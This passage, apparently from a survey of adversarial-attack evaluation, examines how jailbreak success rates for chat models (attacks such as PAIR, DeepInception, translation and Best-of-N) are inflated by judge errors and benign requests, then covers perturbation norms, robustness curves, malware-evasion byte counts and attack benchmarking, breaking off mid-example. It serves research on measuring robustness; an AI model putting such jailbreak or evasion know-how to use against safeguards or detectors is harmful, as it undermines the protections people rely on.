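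Nguyen and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They tested eight attacks on three models, with 50 requests each, and had three judges assess the responses. The keyword judge counts a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. The classifier is a model trained on human preferences between responses. The third judge is the language model Qwen3, instructed to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing the response is. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

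| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

The keyword judge and the classifier ranked Translation first of the eight attacks, while Qwen3 ranked it last. The researchers read Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 of the 50 just translated the request back into English. The keyword judge counts these as successes because they contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker. Qwen3 isn't always the strictest judge, since it gave DeepInception a 37.3% success rate where the classifier found no successes. Nobody has checked this Qwen3 judge against human labels, so its figures may be wrong too.

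*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general chat models used as judges had similar or better precision, at 81% to 94%, but flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. The measured attack success rate equals the true rate times the share of harmful responses flagged, divided by the precision. On these responses, the measured rate would therefore be about 17% above the true rate with the classifier and about 93% below it with the worst chat model.

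In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) used 6,642 human labels to check how judges' errors vary between attacks. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did little better than guessing. This is partly because the labels cover only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore measures accuracy on hard cases, and accuracy over all responses would be higher.

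A judge's precision can differ enough between attacks to change their ranking. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, had the highest reported success rate. It came last once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack. This correction removes false successes but doesn't restore real ones that the judge missed, so the corrected rates are not exact either.

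Judge errors especially inflate best-of-N success rates, because each extra try gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, and its mistakes are independent, an attack that fails on all 50 tries for every request will still appear to succeed on about 39.5% of requests (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Nguyen and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that a judge needs to be checked on the whole best-of-N procedure, because good accuracy on single responses isn't enough.

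For single tries, one can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

*a* = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for model B. The correction requires human labels for each combination of attack and model, covering both the responses the judge accepted and those it rejected, and few studies have such labels.

### Requests that were never harmful

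A success rate can also mislead if some of the test requests are harmless. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, 31% of them "succeeded" on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna, and in some categories the figure was 80% or more. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous, such as "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" In the political activities category, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly fine for two. Several just asked whether the model could do something, without asking it to do it.

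Answering such a question is not a failure of the model, so an attack that gets an answer has not evaded anything. The innocuous requests raise every attack's score and make the differences between attacks look smaller than they are. They also weaken the result for repeated requests, since the 83% on Llama 2 7B comes from these same 160 requests. The 50% that Nguyen and colleagues found after 100 tries is better evidence, because their requests are more plainly harmful.

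Comparing success rates between categories is even riskier. If an attack succeeds on 80% of political requests and 40% of requests about crime, the gap may exist only because the political requests were milder.

### Randomness and confidence intervals

Running the same attack on the same model with the same list of requests can give a different success rate the second time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured this variation using four attacks, five models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and two versions of the judge Llama Guard. They repeated each attack with five random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices.

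Under a stricter definition of success, the judge had to return a verdict of "harmful" ten times in a row. Rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, and the rate for the PAIR attack dropped from 96% to 80%. Randomness in the judge's verdicts caused the entire drop. When the judge's temperature was zero, so that it gave the same verdict every time, the rates did not fall. At higher temperatures, a borderline response that the judge flags 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten such verdicts in a row. The Crescendo attack's rate under the ten-verdict rule was 86% with the judge's temperature at zero and 32% at its highest setting.

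The order of the attacks stayed the same throughout, which is reassuring for anyone who only wants a ranking. But although a zero temperature makes a judge consistent, the judge can still make the same mistake every time.

Changing the seed moved most rates by at most 20 points, but moved one group of Best-of-N results by 50. These shifts are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about its sample size. The main text refers to a set of ten requests, where one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points, but the appendix calculates margins of error for 1,000.

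Those margins are Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. If an attack succeeds in a share *p* of *n* tests, the 95% interval runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

This confidence interval still works when the success rate *p* is close to 0 or 1, unlike those from simpler formulas. The number of tests, *n*, needs to be chosen carefully. Monteuuis and colleagues count 1,000 requests with five seeds each as 5,000 tests, which gives an interval from 78.9% to 81.1% for a success rate of 80%. If the five runs on a request nearly always agree, they add little information, and the interval should be closer to the one for 1,000 tests, which runs from 77.4% to 82.4%.

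A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the translation attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to the keyword judge and in 4 of 150 according to Qwen3. If the cases are independent, the intervals are roughly 92% to 98% and 1% to 7%. Both are narrow, but at least one is far from the share of responses that would help an attacker.

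### Pairing each attack with a baseline

The industry consortium MLCommons has built a benchmark around some of these lessons. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe a test of eight openly available models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. Each model receives every request in its original form and again in versions altered by jailbreaks, one response at a time. The same automated judge assesses both. The headline measure, the resilience gap, is

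share of safe responses to the original requests − share of safe responses to the altered ones.

Across all models and the 11 attacks that counted towards the results, the rate of unsafe responses rose 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack. Comparing each rate under attack with the rate without one matters most when the rates without an attack differ. For requests about violent crime, attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 1.56% to 16.67%. For requests for sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The two categories therefore had similar rates under attack, although the attacks had opposite effects on them.

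The benchmark also addresses two of the faults above. It gives original and altered requests the same number of tries, so repetition can't produce the gap between them. To exclude harmless requests, the team kept only those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models in a preliminary test, and two people then picked the ones with a clearly harmful aim.

The weak point is the judge, which missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones in a check against human labels. If these error rates held across the benchmark, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of responses whatever the true rate, but it flagged only 18.65%. Correcting for these error rates gives a true rate of about −42%, which is impossible. The judge's false positive rate must therefore be lower on the benchmark than in the check, but it is not known how much lower.

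Subtracting the baseline removes the judge's errors only if they are equally common with and without an attack. Suppose that every response is safe, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of responses to plain requests and 12% of the stranger responses that altered requests tend to produce. The benchmark would then report a gap of 7 points when the true gap is zero. Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning that the judge flagged fewer of their responses under attack. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the altered requests, or given answers that the judge couldn't decode. The MLCommons team say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

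They are also careful when comparing the benchmark with its earlier version, which found a gap of 19.8 points. The models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since, so the drop to 7.57 is no evidence that chat models have become safer.

### Which of these faults affect malware and image detectors

Most malware and image detectors always give the same output for the same input. If such a detector blocks a file once, resending the unmodified file 50 times will not help the attacker. A version that gets through will keep getting through until someone updates the detector, whereas a jailbreak prompt that worked once may fail on the next try.

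The number of tries still matters because the attacks make random choices. An attack that can submit 2,500 versions of a file has a big advantage over one limited to 20. A control that makes random permitted changes with the same number of submissions, like the one in McFadden and colleagues' malware tests, serves the same purpose as repeating an unmodified request to a chatbot. Some defences, such as switching off features at random, also make the detector unpredictable, so the formula for repeated tries applies much as it does to a chatbot.

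Judging whether an attack succeeded is easier with these detectors than with chatbots, but still necessary. Schwinn and colleagues note that in most fields researchers can assess robustness directly, because classification tasks are simple. No judge has to interpret the detector's label. But an evasion counts only if the altered file still does its harm, or if a person would still see the same thing in the altered image, and that takes a separate check. If a check on altered malware passes 1% of broken files by mistake, an attack that tries hundreds of versions will probably find one of them, as it would with a chatbot's judge that had the same error rate.

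Malware test sets can also contain harmless files labeled as malware, much like the question about dating apps. EMBER2024 takes its labels from antivirus products, which will sometimes be wrong about the same file. Getting a harmless file past a filter does an attacker no good, but it still counts as an evasion. Using only files that the filter originally caught doesn't solve this, since a filter trained on the same labels may have learned the same mistakes.

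Maple, Kumar and Tapwal cite a 2026 study of medical image classifiers by Curl and colleagues, who found that an attack's success rate does not always reflect how much it changes an image or how good the altered image looks. Two attacks could therefore each fool a classifier on 90% of scans, one with changes that no radiologist would notice and the other with changes that anyone could see.

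## How far the input must be changed

Researchers also measure how far each attack has to change its inputs, to distinguish between attacks that succeed equally often. Most of this work is on image classifiers, where any wrong label usually counts as an evasion.

The basic quantity is the smallest evading change. For an input *x*, it is the change *δ* that solves

minimise ‖*δ*‖, subject to the detector mislabelling *x* + *δ*,

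where *δ* lists the change to each value in the input (each pixel's colours, for example) and ‖*δ*‖ is its size. Finding the exact answer is usually too hard for a neural network, so researchers run an attack and record the smallest change it finds. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that this distance can equal or exceed the true minimum but never fall below it.

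### Four ways to measure a change

The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Suppose one attack changes an input's four values by (3, 0, −4, 0) and another changes them by (2, 2, 2, 2).

| Norm | What it measures | (3, 0, −4, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many values changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | Sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 7 | 8 |
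| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 5 | 4 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | 4 | 2 |

The first attack made the smaller change under L0 and L1, and the second made the smaller change under L2 and L-infinity. L1 and L2 are given by (Σ|*δᵢ*|^*p*)^(1/*p*) with *p* equal to 1 and 2, and L-infinity is the limit of this formula as *p* grows.

A perturbation budget is a limit on one of these norms. Biggio and colleagues set an L0 budget of *n* words per email for their spam attack. For images, a common choice is an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

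The choice of norm strongly affects how classifiers rank. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier that best resisted L-infinity changes ranked in the bottom half under L0, L1 and L2. Another, trained to resist L1 changes, ranked in the top three under each of those norms but 16th under L-infinity.

### What a single distance or success rate hides

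Suppose a detector catches five malicious inputs, and two attacks then search for the smallest change that lets each input evade the detector. They find these distances, all measured in the same norm.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Attack B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.4 | 5 |

A has the better median, but B has the better mean. The median doesn't depend on how much the hard inputs must be changed, so A's would still be 3 if inputs 4 and 5 needed a change of 1,000. The mean does, but it is undefined if the attack fails on any input. If an evaluator leaves out the failures, a version of A that failed on inputs 4 and 5 would have a mean of 2 and look much better than A.

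The success rate at a fixed budget is the share of inputs whose distance is no larger than the budget. At a budget of 3, A succeeds on 60% of inputs and B on none, but these rates don't show that B needs only a slightly larger budget on every input. At a budget of 7, A still succeeds on 60%, while B succeeds on all five inputs.

In *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers tend to report only the success rate for attacks that work within a budget, and only the mean or median distance for attacks that look for the smallest change. Readers then can't compare the two kinds of attack, or tell whether an attack would eventually succeed if allowed larger changes. An attack that still fails with a very large budget may have a bug.

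### Curves that cross

A security evaluation curve plots the detector's accuracy under attack against the attack budget, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single budget. With five inputs, the curve starts at 100% and drops by 20 points at each distance in the table above.

| Budget | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under A (%) | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
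| Accuracy under B (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lower curve means a stronger attack. Attack A is stronger at budgets from 1 to 4, B is stronger from 6 to 13, and the two are equal at 5 and 14. Reporting results at a single budget can therefore make either attack look stronger, depending on which budget is chosen.

Biggio and colleagues plotted a curve of this kind for their spam filters in 2014. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), Göpfert proposed replacing results at single budgets with such curves. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues used them to compare 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers. For attacks that need a budget set in advance, they searched for the smallest budget at which each image fooled the classifier.

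Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences could change with the budget. PGD-AT and TRADES both train a classifier on attacked images. Under an attack called BIM, TRADES did better on both accuracy at 8/255 (56.8% against 48.3%) and median distance (0.037 against 0.030, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1). But the curves of accuracy against budget for attacks like this one showed TRADES ahead at small budgets such as 0.05 and behind at large ones such as 0.15. They "strongly advise" researchers to use curves as their main measure. Still, 0.15 is nearly five times the usual 8/255, so someone who cares only about small changes could reasonably ignore this reversal.

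In their results, the ranking of two transfer attacks also depends on the measure. Against an undefended classifier, the single-step attack FGSM did marginally better at 8/255, leaving 72.9% accuracy compared with 73.3% for DIM, which takes many small steps. But FGSM's median distance was 0.067 and DIM's was 0.052. Reporting only the accuracy at 8/255 would make the attacks look about equal, even though DIM needed clearly smaller changes to fool the classifier on half of the images.

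Rankings can also flip within the usual range of budgets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares four defended CIFAR-10 classifiers at 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and finds three different rankings. One classifier had the lowest error rate of the four at 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). The paper also proves that, for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust than the second at every budget in one set and less robust at every budget in the other. The same is easy to show for two attacks and a finite number of budgets, because one can choose the distances freely. Of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues checked from three major conferences, 12 reported results for only one budget.

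When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking. Some of these moves may reflect small differences, since models with nearly equal accuracy swap places easily. With L-infinity changes, only one pair of classifiers swapped places at a budget above the standard one.

### What the area under the curve decides

The area under the curve turns the whole curve into one number:

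area = ∫ accuracy(*ε*) d*ε*, from *ε* = 0 to a chosen upper limit.

A smaller area means a stronger attack. If the detector catches every input before the attack, the area equals the mean distance, with any distance beyond the largest budget counted as that budget. Up to a budget of 14, the area is 6 for A and 5.4 for B, so B is stronger. Up to a budget of 7, A's last two distances both count as 7, so its area is 4 while B's is still 5.4, and A is stronger.

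AttackBench uses this area to score how close an attack comes to the best known result. To set the limit, it takes the best result of any tested attack on each input and finds the smallest budget at which these combined results leave the detector with no correct answers. For A and B, the best distances are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, so the limit is 7 and A wins. This rule prevents evaluators from picking a convenient limit, but it makes the limit depend on which attacks they include. With A alone, the limit would be 14.

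Whatever the limit, the area gives every budget below it equal weight, so the step from 0 to 1 counts as much as the step from 6 to 7. That is an assumption about attackers, and often a poor one. If a change larger than 4 would expose the attacker, A is clearly better, and results above 4 shouldn't count. If changes of up to 10 are safe, B gets all five inputs through and A gets only four. Scionis and colleagues, who use the area to rank defences, acknowledge that it doesn't show whether a defence is more robust to small changes or to large ones. They advise people choosing between two defences to consider which part of the curve matters for their use.

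### Separating how often from how close

Another approach keeps two numbers instead of one. In Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, the smallest evading change for an input *x* is written *ρ*(*x*), and two measures describe how it behaves below a budget *ε*:

adversarial frequency = Pr[*ρ*(*x*) ≤ *ε*],

adversarial severity = E[*ρ*(*x*) | *ρ*(*x*) ≤ *ε*].

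Frequency is the share of inputs on which evasion is possible within the budget. Severity is the average distance for those inputs only, and a lower severity is worse for the detector. Bastani and colleagues defined both as properties of a classifier, but one can also calculate them for an attack from the distances it finds. At a budget of 7, attack B works on more inputs than attack A (a frequency of 100% against 60%), but its successful changes are larger on average (a severity of 5.4 against 2).

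Severity is misleading on its own because it leaves out the attack's failures. If someone improved A so that input 4 needed a change of 6 instead of 10, A's frequency would rise to 80%, but its severity would go from 2 to 3, as if the attack had become weaker. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important measure and use severity to separate classifiers with similar frequencies. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) still gives the same advice.

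*An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2018) objects that severity is useless for attacks such as FGSM that always use the whole L-infinity budget, because every distance then equals the budget. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) bases new measures on frequency and severity, but defines severity as the average smallest distance over all inputs, with no budget. By that definition, A's severity is 6 instead of 2, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses.

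Both measures also depend on the attack used to estimate *ρ*. Bastani and colleagues retrained a network on adversarial examples from an existing algorithm. The network then looked more robust when they tested it with that algorithm, but not with their own, more accurate one.

A security evaluation curve already contains both numbers. If the detector catches every input before the attack, frequency is the distance from the curve up to 100% at the chosen budget, and

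severity = *ε* − (area between the curve and 100%, up to *ε*) ÷ frequency.

For A at a budget of 7, this is 7 − (3 ÷ 0.6) = 2. The pair is a compact summary for someone who already knows which budget matters, but it does not help anyone choose a budget.

### Do people notice small changes?

All of these measures assume that smaller changes are better for the attacker. The reasons to think so for images are that a small change should preserve the image's meaning, so that the classifier's new label is wrong, and that viewers should not notice it.

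Norms do not reliably measure how much a change alters an input's meaning. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift of an image can produce a large distance even though people can barely see it. In the extreme case of alternating black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the full range, but the picture still shows the same stripes. Conversely, removing a few important edges can change what people see while keeping the distance small.

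In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether norms predict what people notice. Participants increased a change to a photograph (of a panda, a macaw or a cat) step by step until they could just see it, and the researchers kept the results of the 42 people who passed all the attention checks. If people perceived images according to some norm, every just-noticeable change to a photograph would have the same size in that norm. For the panda, the median L1 size was 1,068,581 for changes in the direction chosen by FGSM, which are spread across the image, but 8,928 for changes to 96 scattered pixels. The L2 and L-infinity norms failed similar tests.

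One comparison ruled out all the other values of *p*. The researchers changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, each by the same amount *a*. The size of such a change is *a* × 288^(1/*p*) wherever the values are, so any norm of this kind predicts that people will notice the change at the same *a*. The median *a* at which participants noticed was 62 when the changes were scattered at random and 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Of the measures tested, the norm with *p* = 3 came closest to the human results, but it didn't fit them either. The study used only three photographs, and participants could look back at the original, which people outside a laboratory often can't do.

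Perceptual measures try to do better. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small patches of two images in brightness, contrast and structure. For one pair of patches, it is

SSIM = [(2*μ*₁*μ*₂ + *c*₁)(2*σ*₁₂ + *c*₂)] ÷ [(*μ*₁² + *μ*₂² + *c*₁)(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + *c*₂)],

where *μ* is a patch's average brightness, *σ*² its variance, *σ*₁₂ the covariance between the patches, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ small constants that avoid division by zero. The average over all patches is 1 for identical images and lower for different ones. LPIPS instead compares how a trained neural network represents the two images. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025), which uses both, describes LPIPS as correlating well with human perception. A lower LPIPS value means more similar images.

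There is fairly good evidence that LPIPS tracks what people notice on average. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), people judged whether pairs of original and attacked images were the same, for seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The rate at which they noticed a difference correlated with LPIPS at r = 0.94, and LPIPS did better than the L2 norm even when its network was untrained. Sen and colleagues, however, found that neither SSIM nor distances based on a deep network fitted their data. The two results are compatible, because a measure can follow the general trend across attacks and still be wrong about a particular photograph or a change around an animal's eyes.

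Attacks with similar SSIM can also differ in LPIPS, and vice versa. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests two versions of an attack with the same budget. Both had an SSIM of about 0.96, but LPIPS was about 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, changes with a budget of 16/255 also had an average LPIPS of 0.24, but their SSIM was only 0.63. The two papers used different images, which may explain part of the gap. *RAID* does not describe even its smallest changes, at 8/255, as imperceptible, because low measured distortion doesn't prove that people can't see the changes.

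These numbers are easier to interpret when compared with those for everyday edits. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for an attack with a budget of 8/255. Resaving the images as high-quality JPEGs gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. By this measure, the attack changed the images about as much as a tiny crop, although some of its changes were visible on close inspection.

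Attacks with the same budget can differ a lot in how visible they are. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 attacked images, ten from each of four attacks with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these figures measure the attacks' relative visibility, not how often people would notice them in ordinary use.

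Spreading a change out may help hide it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compares changes of about the same L1 size and finds that capping how much each pixel can change keeps images closer to the originals, as measured by LPIPS. It did not test this on people. Large changes can also look natural. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) altered colours and textures by large L-infinity distances without a notable drop in how often viewers preferred the altered image.

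Norms are most reliable as a guide to what people notice when the changes are very small. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked people to spot attacked images and found that they almost always missed the smallest changes but noticed larger ones fairly often. An attack that succeeds at 1/255 is therefore very likely to go unnoticed. If one attack needs 8/255 and another needs 12/255, the norm alone is weak evidence about which one people would notice less.

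### When nobody looks at the file

Neither reason for preferring small changes applies to malware. Whether a program is malicious depends on what it does, not on how its bytes look to a person. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) argue that a file with 1,000 changed bytes is still valid malware if it still does its harm, and that changing 100 bytes isn't inherently more obvious than changing 10. For example, any number of changes inside a comment in a web page's code will leave the page looking the same. Malware authors already encrypt their programs or rewrite them in equivalent code, which can change almost every byte of a file.

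If attack A must change 10 bytes and attack B must change 1,000, and both get the same working files past the same filter, A's smaller change gives a criminal little advantage unless something limits the changes, such as a file format with little spare room. In that case, the threat model should include the limit, and the attacks should be compared by their success rates within it.

Nasr and colleagues nevertheless report the number of changed bytes in their study of the model that sorts files for Gmail's malware scanners. Their attacks on undefended models eventually succeeded every time, so the success rate alone could not distinguish them. They also argue that a malware classifier is easier to evade when the attacker may change more of the file, so the number of bytes roughly indicates the attack's difficulty. If changing very few bytes is enough, the detector is fragile, even though the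 attacker did not need to change so few. Changing 13 bytes fooled the original model 90% of the time, whereas a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to fool an improved version 20% of the time.

Distance is useful for finding weak detectors, because a small distance proves that a small change to the input can evade detection. A large distance doesn't prove that the detector is robust, since a better search might find a smaller change, and an attacker who can freely rewrite the file has no reason to keep the change small.

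## How close an attack comes to the best attack known

When an attack fails or needs a large change to the input, either the classifier is hard to fool or the attack is poor. Many defences that looked strong had only been tested against weak attacks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) notes that other researchers had already broken over half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference.

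An evaluator could tell the two explanations apart by comparing the attack's change with the smallest change that would have worked. The smallest change is rarely known, so researchers usually compare an attack's result with the best result any attack has found.

### Computing the smallest change exactly

Many image classifiers are neural networks built from units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If we fix which of the two each unit does, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. But *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this as the main bottleneck. The paper's algorithm, Reluplex, avoids trying them all by setting the ReLUs aside at first and solving only the linear part. The paper uses it to check properties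 of 45 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs.

There is probably no method that can quickly find the smallest change that fools the classifier for every network. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change within a given budget fools a ReLU classifier. A method that always did this in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in the large class NP, so P would equal NP. The proof uses networks that compute logical formulas, so that fooling the network means finding values that make the formula true. Finding the smallest change is at least as hard, because its size answers the yes-or-no question for every budget.

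Approximating the minimum is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, under the L1 norm, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln *n* of the true minimum for networks with *n* neurons, unless P = NP. Finding the exact answer remains hard even without finely tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added random noise to every weight and showed that no exact method runs in polynomial time, averaged over the noise, for every starting network, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems quickly.

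All these results are about the worst case. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely anyone is to train one, so ordinary networks may well be easier.

### Grading attacks against exact answers

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to evaluate an attack called CW on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took ten images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong digits. Starting from the change CW had found, they used Reluplex to check whether a smaller change would also work, and narrowed the range until they knew the size of the smallest successful change to within 0.001, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

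Under the L-infinity norm, the smallest successful change was on average about 12% smaller than the one CW found, so CW did fairly well. But in many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. CW uses gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that looks best locally, and it can get stuck at a change that no small adjustment improves. Starting with a random step didn't help much, but when CW started with a small step towards the smallest change, it found that change.

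Only 38 of the 90 L-infinity runs finished, even though the network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. CW's average distance was 0.042 in the finished runs and 0.063 over all 90, so the exact answers mostly cover cases where a small change was enough.

Exact distances can also show that a defence works. Reluplex solved the same 35 cases for the original network and a version trained on attacked images. The smallest change that fooled the network averaged 0.039 for the original and 0.165 for the defended version, about 4.2 times as large. A weak attack can't explain this increase, since no attack could have succeeded with a smaller change.

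Marro and Lombardi ran six attacks, plus random noise, on about 2,250 images from each of two datasets, and kept the smallest evading change that any of them found for each image. On average, this change was 4.1% larger than the exact minimum on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10. A faster version of the pool, which took about eight hours on one ordinary computer, gave similar results of 4.7% and 2.0%.

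This is encouraging, but the networks were again tiny, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and on CIFAR-10 they labelled only 32% to 56% of unaltered images correctly. The experiment still took about 45,000 hours of processor-core time. The results also exclude the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases that the exact method left unsolved, and the pool may have done worse on those.

Today's exact tools can handle larger networks, but they usually solve an easier problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven such tools. For each image, a tool had to prove that no change within a given budget alters the label, or find one that does. The benchmarks included classifiers for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and VGGNet-16, a large image classifier. Each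 benchmark had a total time limit of six hours, which leaves 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100, and a tool scored no points if it ran out of time.

To find the smallest change with such a tool, one would have to run it at many budgets, and any of the runs might time out. The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

For larger classifiers, a pool of attacks has to serve as the reference. AttackBench, in which Cinà and colleagues compare 102 attack implementations, is the most thorough attempt at this for image classifiers.

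Every attack gets at most 2,000 passes through the classifier per image. A forward pass computes the classifier's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which shows how small changes to each pixel would affect that output. An attack that needs one of each per step can therefore take 1,000 steps. To enforce the limit without editing the attacks' code, Cinà and colleagues wrap the classifier in a program that counts passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the program returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but stops making progress.

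The wrapper also records the smallest evading change the attack finds at any point, because some implementations return only their last attempt, which may not be their best. Attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget run ten times per image. The budget doubles after a failure and halves after a success until one budget has failed and another has succeeded, and the remaining runs narrow the range between them. All ten runs share the 2,000 passes.

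AttackBench then pools the results by taking the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. This gives two security evaluation curves for each classifier, one for the attack being scored and one for the pool. Local optimality, the attack's score on that classifier, compares the areas under the two:

local optimality = (*ρε*₀ − attack's area) ÷ (*ρε*₀ − pool's area).

Here *ρ* is the classifier's accuracy before any attack, and *ε*₀ is the smallest budget at which the pool leaves no image correctly labelled. An attack that never succeeds within *ε*₀ has an area of *ρε*₀ and scores 0, while one that matches the pool on every image scores 1.

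When the classifier labels every input correctly before the attack, each input contributes *ε*₀ minus the attack's distance, or zero if that distance is larger than *ε*₀. The attack's score is the sum of these contributions divided by the same sum for the pool.

Cinà and colleagues average an attack's local optimality over several classifiers to get its global optimality, and they rank the attacks separately for each norm.

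### How a third attack can reverse the order of two others

Suppose a classifier labels four inputs correctly, and three attacks find the distances below.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.714 | 0.5 |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.857 | 0 |
| Attack C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 1 |

With only A and B in the pool, the best distances are 1, 2, 2 and 4, so *ε*₀ is 4. The pool's total is 3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 7. Attack A's total is 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 5, and B's is 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6. B therefore ranks higher, with a score of 6/7 against A's 5/7.

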